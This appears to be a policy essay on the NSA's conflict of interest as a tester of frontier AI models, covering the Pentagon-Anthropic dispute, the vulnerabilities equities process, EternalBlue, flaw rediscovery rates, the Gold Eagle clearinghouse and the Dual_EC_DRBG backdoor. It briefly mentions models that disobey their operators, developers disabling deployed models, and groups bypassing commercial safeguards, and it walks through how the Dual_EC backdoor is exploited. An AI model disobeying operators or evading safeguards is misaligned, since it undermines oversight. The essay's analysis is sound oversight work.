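The Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, has also pressed a developer to loosen its safeguards. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic were negotiating a contract worth $200 million. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the department wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When the company refused to drop them, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain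 risk, which shut it out of defence work.

Anthropic challenged the label in two courts, under two statutes, and got opposite results. In August a judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation" and found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority said the department reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

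The department has reason to worry, because an army can't depend on a tool that its supplier might switch off during an operation. The June memorandum turns this concern into general policy by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system they rely on without the government's knowledge and approval. It also requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though it allows waivers of up to a year.

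Still, the dispute shows how a customer's interests can conflict with a safety measure. The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on the model because it wanted to do more with it. The NSA reportedly kept using Mythos while its own department argued in court that Anthropic's products were a danger. None of this involved scoring a safety test, and there is no evidence that the dispute affected one. But the dispute makes it harder to assume that a department that wants to buy powerful models will be neutral about the limits on them. According to Tom's Hardware, the Pentagon did accept some safety clauses in its deal with OpenAI, so it does not resist all limits.

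#### "But the scheme is voluntary"

Developers can refuse to take part. On this view, the NSA sees an unreleased model only if the developer hands it over. The agency also has a reason not to misuse early access, since a company that caught it doing so could stop cooperating.

It is debatable how freely companies can choose whether to join the testing scheme. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order "voluntary in form" but stresses how extensive a system it creates for reviewing models before release. The memorandum's threat to end contracts does not cover refusal to join the scheme, but a company that sells to the defence department might still hesitate to refuse.

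The objection also doesn't address part of the premise. A developer's consent makes it fairer for the government to have the model, but it doesn't remove the monitor's conflict of interest in later decisions. A patient who freely chooses a surgeon still has reason to care whether the surgeon owns the company that makes the implant. The threat to stop cooperating works only if the developer finds out what the agency did.

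In June, parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 because of the export control dispute, which is better evidence against the premise. On that occasion, other officials' decisions mattered more to the agency's hackers than anything its testers did. The NSA's judgements are one of several influences on what the agency gains.

### Premise 3: outsiders cannot check

The NSA has good reasons to keep its tests secret. Publishing its hacking tasks would show attackers which techniques work. Developers could also train their models on the answers, so a high score would mean little. Tasks based on the agency's own methods would reveal those methods to the foreign governments it spies on. A civilian tester would also have to withhold some material for the first two reasons.

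Other officials can also check work that is kept secret from the public. The Treasury and CISA share responsibility for the benchmark, and neither has an offensive mission. The White House memorandum requires the NSA's director and others to submit standard methods for testing national security AI to the President's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, who review them before any publication. However, those methods are for judging AI that the security agencies will use, so the NSA's director is helping to write tests for products the agency wants.

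In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Nguyen and Horowitz assess this arrangement in separate essays. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, describes it as bringing testing "in-house", whereas the Biden administration had routed frontier-model testing through NIST. He is broadly sympathetic to the new approach and thinks a government that depends on technology it cannot build needs its own way to verify it.

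How much outsiders can check depends on the decision. If the NSA failed to designate a model that was excellent at hacking, independent researchers could discover the mistake by testing the model after its release, if they knew about the decision. They would have no similar way to tell whether a hacking unit had borrowed the model during the 30 days, or whether a tester had found a flaw in hospital software and kept quiet about it. The premise is too strong for designation decisions, but about right for how the agency uses early access and what it chooses not to share.

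### Premise 4: existing safeguards do not make up for this

Defenders of the present arrangement can point to the law, the chain of command, the courts and Congress.

In August Kosiba promised that a human would always "double-, triple-check" that the NSA's use of AI complied with the law. He was talking about surveillance law and the agency's internal rules, which mainly restrict whom it may spy on and how. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy organisation EPIC accuses the June memorandum of paying "lip service" to those protections. But even if the agency obeyed every surveillance rule, it could still set the threshold for covered models where it suits its hackers, because those rules have a different purpose.

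The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads responsible for the lawful use of AI. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who co-wrote the Council on Foreign Relations assessment, approves of this and sees more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits. He also warns that the system works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks and balances, and he asks whether anyone trusts this White House to do so. Even with trustworthy people, a chain of command that holds a monitor accountable to superiors who want more offensive capability will not correct a bias in favour of that capability.

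Courts can intervene, as Anthropic's partial victory shows. However, both the executive order and the memorandum contain the standard clause saying they create no rights enforceable against the government in court. A company that objected to being designated the maker of a covered frontier model would therefore have to rely on some other law. The company would at least know about its designation, while a hospital that never received a warning would not know it had anything to complain about.

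Congress is a more promising check. The intelligence committees can receive classified information, and their members don't run hacking operations. But they depend heavily on what the agencies choose to tell them, and they can't readily share what they learn with the public. They may also want more offensive capability themselves, much as lawmakers pressed the Minerals Management Service for more drilling. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August 2026 lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy while the White House was arranging secret safety measures with companies. Nguyen does not think the executive should be solely responsible, and he wants Congress to write the memorandum's testing and accountability provisions into law and pay for independent evaluation.

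Most of these safeguards address unlawful or unaccountable use of AI rather than biased testing. The requirement that the Treasury and CISA help build the benchmark addresses biased testing most directly. It could be a good safeguard if both had people able to challenge the NSA on hacking, but CISA had shrunk badly and still lacked access to Mythos when the NSA already had it. The premise holds on the public evidence, but even moderate changes, mostly to CISA's staffing and access, would weaken it considerably.

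### The case for involving the agency

This matters because the NSA has much to contribute. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the technical skill and staff to test the best models by attacking them and to handle an unexpected encryption crisis. "Only" is an exaggeration, given CAISI's record of testing models. But tens of thousands of people work at the NSA's Fort Meade compound in Maryland, where some of the world's most advanced hacking and code-breaking takes place. Testers who have spent years breaking into defended networks are more likely to notice when a model's odd failure came close to succeeding.

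The agency also has secret intelligence about what adversaries are doing. Uren discusses a Google report on criminal and state-sponsored groups that bypass the safeguards on commercial models on a large scale, cycling through free trials to stay anonymous. He worries that, if the government stays out, companies will portray their safeguards as strong while releasing models to earn more revenue. An intelligence agency can sometimes see who is evading a safeguard and how, and testers could use this information to make their tasks realistic. A company's own testers would struggle to get the same information, and they have a conflict of interest too.

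Unreleased models are also worth stealing, so they need protection. The NSA says foreign intelligence services are "actively targeting" AI companies' models, research and people. Under the memorandum, the agency and several departments are to form partnerships with willing companies, which may include joint attack exercises, help with vetting staff and better protection for data centres. The memorandum also calls for high-security computing facilities and a range for testing AI. A small civilian office would need years and a lot of money to build anything similar.

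Uren takes a middle position that recognises these strengths. He thinks the intelligence community should help assess models but not control the assessment, and he even saw sense in the proposal for an evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence. He would limit the community's role because AI's effects are so broad. The conflict of interest is a second reason for the limit, and it applies even to cyber testing, where the NSA's expertise is greatest.

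The NSA's skill is a reason to have its staff run or help design tests, the intelligence it collects is a reason to ask its advice, and its secure buildings are a reason to hold tests there. It could do all of this while someone else decided what the results meant and who should hear about them. But that person would have to understand the results. A civilian chief who cannot follow a technical argument about hacking will tend to sign whatever the experts recommend, which would effectively leave the decision to the NSA.

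### Laxity or hoarding

Critics accuse monitors with offensive missions of two nearly opposite faults. One is laxity, in which the monitor lets a dangerous model through because it wants to use it. The memorandum's demand for the best models "without delay" creates some pressure to be lax, since an alarming test result could hold up the agency's own purchase. The other is hoarding, in which the monitor overstates the danger, or simply keeps what it has, so that only the state has the capability. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has raised the concern about hoarding.

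Critics can plausibly call the NSA lax if it approves a model quickly and accuse it of hoarding if it delays one. Because the charge of bias fits both outcomes, neither outcome supports it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the agency favours its own hackers, and then learns that it has delayed a model. If a fair monitor would have been just as likely to delay it, the estimate should stay at 20%.

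A more specific observation can do better. Suppose the access logs show that a hacking unit used the model throughout the delay. Say this would happen 60% of the time with a self-interested monitor and 10% of the time with a fair one. The observation is six times as likely if the agency is self-interested, so the odds of self-interest go from 1 to 4 up to 6 to 4, and the estimate rises from 20% to 60%. The numbers are invented, but they show why critics need to say in advance what they expect at each decision:

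| Decision | A lax monitor | A hoarding monitor | A fair monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designating a model | Leaves models it already uses below the threshold, despite high scores elsewhere | Designates models that other testers consider ordinary | Reaches verdicts that roughly match other testers' scores |
| Examining it before release | Cuts the examination short for models it is keen to deploy | Takes all 30 days, while hacking units use the model | Takes as long as the tests need, and only testers use the model |
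| Selecting early users | Has no strong preference | Chooses few, mostly its own contractors | Chooses makers of widely used software and operators of critical infrastructure |
| Handling flaws the model finds | Reports them, but gives the work little time | Keeps the most useful ones | Reports them promptly |
| Finding that a model disobeys its operators | Plays it down | Stresses it as a reason to hold the model back | Reports it, whoever wants to use the model |

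Some of these signs are weak by themselves. For example, the NSA's verdicts could differ from other testers' scores simply because its tasks are harder. The pattern across several decisions would be more informative, and so would the access logs that the August framework reportedly requires. An auditor with the right clearance could use those logs to answer the question about hacking units fairly easily.

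The evidence released so far points more towards hoarding than laxity, but only weakly. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the two June directives as a shift to a "custodial" stance. Without the reasons for them, the rejections that VandeHei reported would fit hoarding and honest caution equally well. There is stronger evidence in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), where two anonymous sources say the NSA is considering a requirement that it get a first look at any significant AI-assisted code-breaking result. An agency that wanted to hoard such results would ask for this, but an agency worried about Chinese theft might ask for it too.

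In the same week, the NSA publicly urged organisations to replace vulnerable encryption, sooner than even the AI companies had expected. This counts against hoarding, because an agency bent on keeping an advantage would have stayed silent as long as it could. But researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had found the weaknesses themselves, so the NSA could not have counted on keeping them secret for long.

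## Software flaws: report them or keep them

An intelligence agency that finds a zero-day must either report it or keep it for its own hackers, because a patch that protects an American hospital also protects a foreign ministry running the same software. Governments were making this choice long before AI models could find flaws, so there is some record of how agencies that both protect and hack computer systems handle it.

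There is a serious case for keeping some flaws secret. Rob Joyce, a former NSA hacking chief who was the White House cybersecurity coordinator in 2017, argued that they help the government act against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (quoted in the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight*, 2017). But while the government keeps a flaw secret, anyone else who finds it can use it against everyone who runs the software. In 2013 a presidential review group, which also proposed splitting up the NSA, recommended fixing flaws quickly in almost all cases and keeping one only briefly, for high-priority intelligence.

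### How the American process works

An equities process is a government procedure for deciding whether to report a software flaw or keep it secret. An "equity" is an agency's stake in a flaw. The United States created its process in 2010 and revealed it in 2014, after Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known for two years about Heartbleed, a severe flaw in widely used encryption software. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied the report and said that a formal process favoured disclosure. But Zetter's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* quotes Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, as saying that the full process did not operate in its first years. The NSA internally reviewed the flaws it knew about, and the cases did not reach the National Security Council.

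The Trump administration published a new charter in November 2017, after a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked NSA hacking tools, as Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) recounts. The process has six steps:

1. An agency that learns of a flaw, whether from its own staff, a contractor or a foreign partner, submits a description and recommends disclosing or keeping it. The flaw must be newly discovered and not publicly known.
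2. The executive secretariat, which is the NSA, notifies the other agencies within one business day. They have five business days to say whether they have a stake and whether they agree.
3. If they disagree, experts from the agencies concerned discuss the case and try to reach a consensus.
4. If that fails, the Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if necessary.
5. An agency that loses can take the dispute to the National Security Council.
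6. After a decision to disclose, the agency that submitted the flaw normally tells the maker within seven business days. After a decision to keep it, the board looks again every year, or sooner if someone else is exploiting the flaw.

The board can also choose something in between, such as limiting how agencies use the flaw or warning only selected organisations.

Ten departments and agencies sit on the board: the White House budget office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, State, Treasury, Energy and Commerce. The NSA and Cyber Command take part through the Defense Department. A White House official directs the process.

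As secretariat, the NSA circulates cases, arranges discussions and keeps the records. This role gives it no extra vote, but the agency often has a stake in the cases it administers. Without breaking any rule, it could influence a case through how it describes the flaw or which experts it calls.

The charter's criteria fall into four groups. The defensive criteria include how widely the software is used, how easily an attacker could find the flaw, how much damage could follow and whether users would install a patch. The operational criteria cover the flaw's value to intelligence, law enforcement and the military, and whether another method would do. The other two groups cover relations with companies and with foreign partners. The charter says disclosure is in the national interest in the "vast majority of cases", but it gives no formula for weighing the value of stealing a missile plan against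 the risk of leaving a hospital vulnerable. Katie Moussouris, who worked on security strategy at Microsoft, told Zetter that even the software's maker struggles to estimate the risk, because other companies build its code into medical devices and banking machines.

The process exempts flaws from the board's review if an agency buys them under a non-disclosure agreement or gets them from a foreign government under a similar understanding. Agencies must tell the board's chair about these exclusions and give the other members a count. According to Zetter, a seller would want such an agreement if it planned to sell the same flaw to other customers. The exemption therefore covers some of the flaws that other people are most likely to have.

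Almost all of this is policy, which a president can change without Congress. Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher who studies the process, told Zetter he could easily imagine the second Trump administration reversing the default, so that agencies keep a flaw secret unless there is a reason to disclose it.

### What the figures leave out

The government used to say that it disclosed more than 90% of the flaws it reviewed, but it gave no counts. The first official count is in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Agencies disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, of which 29 were new cases and 10 were flaws that the board had kept in earlier years.

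The page doesn't give the number of flaws reviewed, kept or excluded. The law also requires a count of how many disclosed flaws the makers patched, but the intelligence agencies do not collect it. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who published the page, pointed out that outsiders also don't know how often the offensive agencies outvote the defensive ones. That figure would be more useful for judging a conflict of interest than the total is.

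The published numbers are somewhat hard to reconcile with the 90% claim. If the 29 new disclosures were 90% of the new cases, the board kept only about 3 new flaws that year, yet it released 10 old ones. If it usually keeps about as many flaws as it later releases, it kept about 10, and it disclosed 29 of 39 new cases, or 74%. One year of data can't settle this. The board may have been clearing a backlog, or the 90% may include flaws it disclosed eventually.

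The NSA's stockpile of unreported software flaws is probably smaller than many people assume. In 2016, Healey estimated with moderate confidence that the agency held dozens of flaws, though he had expected hundreds (Fortune, 2016).

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing. It let an attacker take over a computer across a network without the user clicking on anything. Nakashima and Timberg reported in the Washington Post in May 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years. Former officials told them that the intelligence it produced was extraordinary, and one compared using it to "fishing with dynamite". Officials had discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to report to Microsoft, but they kept it secret.

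The agency told Microsoft about the flaw after learning that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May, a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread from computer to computer, encrypting files and demanding payment. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's hospital trusts, which cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June, the far more destructive NotPetya attack, which they attributed to Russia, also used EternalBlue.

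WannaCry's victims had not installed a patch that had been available for 59 days, as the NSA's defenders can fairly point out, and reporting a flaw protects only those who apply the fix. But if the NSA had reported the flaw in 2012, users would have had five years to apply the fix instead of two months. According to the Post, the agency had the flaw by about then. Daniel says the agency was reviewing such cases by itself in that period. The public record does not show whether the full board ever considered this flaw.

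Calculations about rediscovery leave out the risk of theft, which is how EternalBlue got out. A target can also capture a tool when the agency uses it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group had been using versions of NSA tools since March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec suggested that the group might have copied the tools from an attack it had observed.

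The EternalBlue case is strong evidence that keeping a flaw can be disastrous, but weaker evidence that the NSA's judgement was biased. Officials may have weighed the risk honestly and underestimated the chance of theft. It is also the worst known case, and outsiders cannot compare it with the attacks that EternalBlue may have helped to prevent, because those remain secret. Still, the NSA benefited from the intelligence and decided for years that the danger was tolerable, while the hospitals that suffered much of the harm had no say.

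### How often others find the same flaw

If nobody else is likely to find a flaw, keeping it secret does the public little harm unless someone steals it. Two studies from 2017 produced quite different estimates of how often others find the same flaw.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied data on about 200 zero-day exploits that a private research group had gathered between 2002 and 2016. They checked which of the underlying flaws had since become public. Because some were still secret, they used survival analysis, a statistical method for estimating lifetimes when some have not yet ended. Flaws lasted 6.9 years on average before becoming public. A quarter lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the group's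 stock.

In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined a much larger sample of more than 4,300 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, the encryption software that contained Heartbleed. They found that between 15% and 20% of the flaws were rediscovered within a year, meaning that more than one person independently reported the same flaw. For Android, the figure reached 20% within 90 days.

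Part of the difference comes from who was looking for flaws. Browser makers pay rewards for them, so many people search the same code with similar tools and often find the same ones. RAND's group wanted flaws that would last and probably avoided the obvious ones, so its stock looks more like an intelligence agency's.

The two studies also used different evidence that a second party had found a flaw. RAND could see only what became public, so if Chinese intelligence had found a flaw and kept quiet, RAND would have counted it as not rediscovered. Herr and colleagues could see duplicate reports in the software makers' records, but people had little reason to report a flaw again once the maker had fixed it. Both methods therefore miss some rediscoveries, so RAND's 5.7% is best read as a minimum for the kind of flaw the NSA keeps, in the years before AI was used to find flaws.

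### Fifty flaws and a faster search

A small yearly risk for each flaw adds up across a stockpile. If others have a chance *r* of finding any given flaw in a year, all *N* flaws stay hidden with probability (1 − *r*)^*N*, and others find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*. With 50 flaws, roughly Healey's "dozens", and RAND's yearly rate of 5.7%, that probability is 1 − 0.943^50, or about 95%.

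At higher rates that figure is close to 100% and tells us little, so the number of flaws others would find and how long a single flaw lasts are more useful measures. The 20% rate below is the top of Herr and colleagues' range, and the 50% rate is a hypothetical one for a world with very capable AI.

| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Chance others find at least one of 50 | Expected number found in a year | Chance a given flaw stays hidden for three years |
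|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 95% | 2.9 | 84% |
| 20% | Over 99.99% | 10 | 51% |
| 50% | Practically 100% | 25 | 12.5% |

To have at least an even chance that none of its flaws is rediscovered within a year, an agency could keep up to 11 flaws at the lowest rediscovery rate, 3 at the middle rate and 1 at the highest.

The formula assumes that all the flaws are equally easy to find and that finding one doesn't affect the chance of finding another. The second assumption is doubtful for AI, since a model that learns to spot one kind of mistake can search for it everywhere. In the extreme case, others find either all 50 flaws or none. At the 5.7% rate, the chance of losing at least one is then only 5.7%, but that is also the chance of losing all 50. The expected number lost is 2.9 whether the discoveries are independent or linked in this way.

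The risk of misuse also depends on who finds the flaw. At a yearly rediscovery rate of 5.7%, if half of the finders are hostile, each flaw has about a 2.9% chance of hostile discovery per year. If AI raises the rate to 20% but defenders do most of the extra searching, the hostile share might fall to a quarter. The yearly chance of hostile discovery would then be 5%, less than double the earlier figure, even though rediscovery would be three and a half times as common.

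Evidence from 2026 suggests rediscovery is becoming more common, though it doesn't give a new value for *r*. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) describes an AI agent that searches commercial software for flaws without access to the source code. The agent found 39 zero-days in Windows, 31 in background services and 8 in drivers, which earned the researchers $203,000 in rewards. General-purpose agents came close to specialised ones at finding flaws but struggled to prove the flaws were real. EternalBlue exploited a flaw in broadly this kind of closed Windows software, which once took rare skill to search.

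Software makers are fixing far more flaws too. Schneier (2026) notes in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* that the Firefox flaws Mozilla fixed with Mythos are permanently closed to attackers. Microsoft's September update fixed a record of roughly 972 flaws, 112 of them critical, according to Schneier's 2026 blog entries on vulnerabilities. Any of those fixes could have closed a hole that an intelligence agency was using. A flaw kept secret is therefore worth less than it used to be, because it probably won't stay open as long.

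Patching has not kept pace with AI's discovery of flaws. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), named after critical flaws in a programming language that many websites use, explains that models produce reports at machine speed, while software maintainers still have to reproduce each flaw, establish whether an attacker could exploit it and decide whom to tell. The security company Mandiant found in March that exploits appeared an average of seven days before patches, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). Hackers can now also turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack within minutes, so disclosure itself can endanger a hospital that takes weeks to install updates.

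One argument for keeping flaws even now is that software may contain a nearly endless supply of them, so fixing one barely helps because attackers will use another. If the supply is limited, each fix makes the software noticeably safer. The security expert Dan Geer raised this question years before Mythos. Microsoft's 972 fixes in a month suggest that the supply is very large. But a large supply also weakens the agency's case for keeping flaws, because it can more easily replace any it gives up. On balance, AI seems to strengthen the case for disclosing flaws and giving more help to those who are slow to patch them. It also makes it much harder to assume that a secret flaw will probably stay secret for years.

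### China's database and its reporting rule

China is a second case, and its security service has been much closer to the public warning system. The China National Vulnerability Database belongs to a body under the Ministry of State Security. The ministry is the country's main civilian intelligence agency, and it also hacks foreign networks.

In 2017 Priscilla Moriuchi and Bill Ladd of Recorded Future, an American threat-intelligence company, compared how quickly this database and its American counterpart listed flaws. On average, the Chinese database listed a flaw 13 days after it first became public, while the American one took 33 days. But the Chinese database was much slower to list some dangerous flaws, including some that Chinese hacking groups were exploiting. Moriuchi and Ladd concluded that the ministry was probably holding back entries while it assessed whether its hackers could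 use them. In 2018 they found that the database had changed the original publication dates of at least 267 of the late entries they had identified, which hid the delays.

The measurements confirm the delays, and the altered dates show that somebody at the database rewrote the record, but the motive is inferred. Serious flaws may take longer to check, and researchers who pick out unusually late entries will find some with a suspicious history. Officials might also have changed the dates out of embarrassment. The delays and altered dates together make deliberate withholding likely, but they don't prove that a delay led the ministry to use any particular flaw. The flaws had already been made public elsewhere, so the delays mainly harmed Chinese organisations that relied on their own government's warnings.

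A rule that took effect in September 2021 requires companies that make network products in China to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it, usually before a patch exists. The rule also restricts researchers' freedom to publish details before a fix is ready or to give them to foreign organisations other than the maker. Later that year, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in software used worldwide, and reported it to the volunteers who maintained the software. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because Alibaba had not promptly reported the flaw to it as well.

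Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso's *Sleight of Hand* (Atlantic Council, 2023) traced how these reports move between agencies and found that an office of the Ministry of State Security had access to some of them. Microsoft noted in 2022 that Chinese state hackers had used more zero-days in the year after the rule took effect, and thought the rule was a likely cause. The timing fits, but the increase could have other explanations, such as better hackers or better detection. The rule gives the security service a chance to exploit reported flaws, but the evidence that it has done so is circumstantial.

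*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) finds no evidence that China changed its disclosure policy around the launch of Mythos. Of 2,099 flaws in Chinese companies' products published between October 2025 and September 2026, 94% were also in the American database, and the other 122 appeared only in the Chinese one. These figures are evidence against large-scale concealment of flaws after publication, but they don't show what the state did with the flaws beforehand or how many others it never published.

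### The American clearinghouse

The United States now also collects reports of unpatched flaws in one place, a clearinghouse that Executive Order 14409 put under the Treasury. The order required the Treasury to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA in setting it up. The clearinghouse is to coordinate scanning for flaws, find and confirm them, and help distribute patches. Participation is voluntary, whereas reporting under China's rule is mandatory.

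The White House launched the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle. The Department of War seems to have a larger part in it than the order requires. The White House's launch statement lists the department among the bodies that worked on the clearinghouse, and *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, describes the department as one of three managers, with the Treasury and CISA. At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run daily operations, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

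Gold Eagle's software receives reports of flaws that AI has found, removes duplicates, checks whether the flaws are real and ranks them. It then sends selected reports to VINCE, a separate platform where researchers, software makers and government staff work on a fix. Until September, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, a research centre sponsored by the defence department, ran VINCE. Such centres must be free of organisational conflicts of interest but must also fully disclose their affairs to their sponsor, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). On 17 September, CISA launched a replacement that it hosts and manages itself (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*). Since 17 November, anyone who wants CISA to act on a report has had to use the new system, according to CERT/CC's *VINCE-NT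 Launching Soon*. The disclosure stage now has a civilian host with no offensive mission, but the change doesn't determine who can see the reports while they are still in Gold Eagle.

#### Can a report reach the hackers?

Nothing in the order prevents agencies from keeping a software flaw secret, and its section on the clearinghouse doesn't limit what participating agencies may do with the flaws they learn about. In late July, K&L Gates found that the administration had published no guidance on data sharing or confidentiality for Gold Eagle. In September, Wiley Rein was still advising companies to look to general law, contract terms or future policies for protection.

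The most relevant general law is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It protects companies that share information about threats and flaws from some lawsuits and from public-records requests. It also limits the government's use of that information to a list of purposes, mainly protecting computer systems from threats. Using a reported flaw to read a foreign ministry's diplomatic cables would seem to fall outside that list. It is less clear whether the list covers using one to learn a foreign hacking group's plans, since the NSA could argue that this protects American systems. The Act also provides for sharing the information across several departments, including the Department of Defense. Its protections apply only under certain conditions, which a report sent through a university's platform might not have met. The law was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress extended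 it.

The equities process applies more clearly to flaws that the clearinghouse discovers itself. The order directs it to discover flaws as well as collect them. If government staff find a flaw using an AI model, it is newly discovered and not publicly known, so on a plain reading of the 2017 charter it should go to the board, which could vote to keep it. The clearinghouse, though set up to fix flaws, could then supply one to government hackers without breaking any rules.

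A flaw that an outsider reports is different, because the finder can tell the maker directly and the government can't expect to keep it secret for long. The risk is that hackers use it before the maker patches it. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive in August that the Carnegie Mellon team lacked the analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could sit for weeks or months. She also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws is a "juicy target" for foreign hackers. A theft would repeat the EternalBlue problem, this time with flaws that outsiders had reported.

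There is no public evidence that an offensive unit has used a report from Gold Eagle. The NSA also supports disclosure. It told Microsoft about a serious Windows flaw in January 2020 and took public credit, and in July 2026 it joined CISA and agencies from Japan and the Netherlands in publishing advice on working with outside researchers, according to NSA (2026). But a company deciding whether to submit a flaw has to consider what the rules allow as well as what has happened so far. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* reports that the programme's success depends on whether industry trusts it enough to share. Dan Lorenc, who heads the software security company Chainguard, doubts that anyone will report to Gold Eagle first. If people who find flaws keep taking them to the software's makers, Gold Eagle's files will be less useful to the NSA's hackers, but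 the government will also have fewer early warnings to pass on to hospitals and power companies.

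## Encryption: one agency that makes and breaks codes

A weakness in an encryption standard endangers users of any company's software that follows the standard, unlike a flaw in a single product such as Windows. The NSA has reasons both to exploit such a weakness and to fix it. It breaks other governments' codes, but it also approves the encryption for American classified systems and advises NIST, which sets the standards for civilian use and must by law consult the agency.

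In 2006 NIST adopted a random number generator that the NSA had promoted and could probably predict. Twenty years later, AI models found mathematical weaknesses in encryption that protects the internet, and the NSA became the main government agency advising on how to respond. Many cryptographers distrust that advice, in large part because of the 2006 generator.

### Two constants and a secret number

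Encryption software needs random numbers for its keys, because anyone who can predict a key can read the messages. Computers usually use a generator to stretch a little true randomness into a long stream of numbers. NIST's 2006 standard included four generators, one of which, Dual_EC_DRBG, was based on elliptic curves and was much slower than the others.

An elliptic curve, as cryptographers use it, is a set of points with a rule for adding two of them to get a third. Adding a point Q to itself s times gives the point sQ. A computer can do this quickly even if s has more than 70 digits, but in 2006 nobody had published a practical way to work back from Q and sQ to s. In its most common version, the generator works as follows, and so does the attack on it:

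1. The standard fixes two points, P and Q, which everyone knows. The generator also holds a secret number, s.
2. To produce output, the generator calculates the point sQ, takes one of its coordinates (a 256-bit number), drops 16 bits and releases the other 240.
3. It then calculates sP and takes a coordinate of that point as its next secret number.
4. Suppose an eavesdropper knows a number d such that P = dQ. After seeing one output, the eavesdropper tries all 65,536 possible values of the missing bits. One of them gives the point sQ.
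5. Multiplying that point by d gives d × sQ = s × dQ = sP, and so the generator's next secret number.
6. The eavesdropper can now calculate all later output. Comparing it with the next real output shows which of the 65,536 guesses was right.

An example with ordinary numbers shows why the fifth step works. Let Q be 7 and d be 3, so that P is 21. If the secret number is 5, the generator releases 5 × 7, or 35. Someone who knows d can multiply 35 by 3 to get 105, which is also 5 × 21, the next secret. Anyone could find d here by dividing 21 by 7, but this division has no easy equivalent on elliptic curves.

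Whoever picks the constants can choose d first and calculate one point from the other. A designer can rule this out by deriving the points from a public recipe. In 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked where Q came from. According to emails that NIST later released, a colleague on the drafting group replied that a public recipe was possible, but that the NSA had rejected the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. The standard was issued without one, and products that needed federal certification had to use the published points.

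The attack works on real connections because web software often sends some random bytes unencrypted before it generates a secret key. In 2014 a team including Stephen Checkoway and Matthew Green put their own constants, for which they knew d, into several commercial products and recovered the keys of encrypted connections, within seconds in the easiest cases.

### What the 2013 disclosures added

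Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft described the problem in a short conference talk in August 2007. They said that whoever had chosen the constants could have a back door, but they didn't accuse anyone of planting one. The generator stayed in the standard for years afterwards.

In September 2013 the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica reported on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described a programme, costing about $250 million a year, to make commercial encryption easier for the agency to break, partly by influencing standards. The Times wrote that internal memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness Shumow and Ferguson found, and that the agency had become the standard's "sole editor". That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had a $10 million contract with the security company RSA, which made Dual_EC_DRBG the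 default in a widely used software toolkit. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

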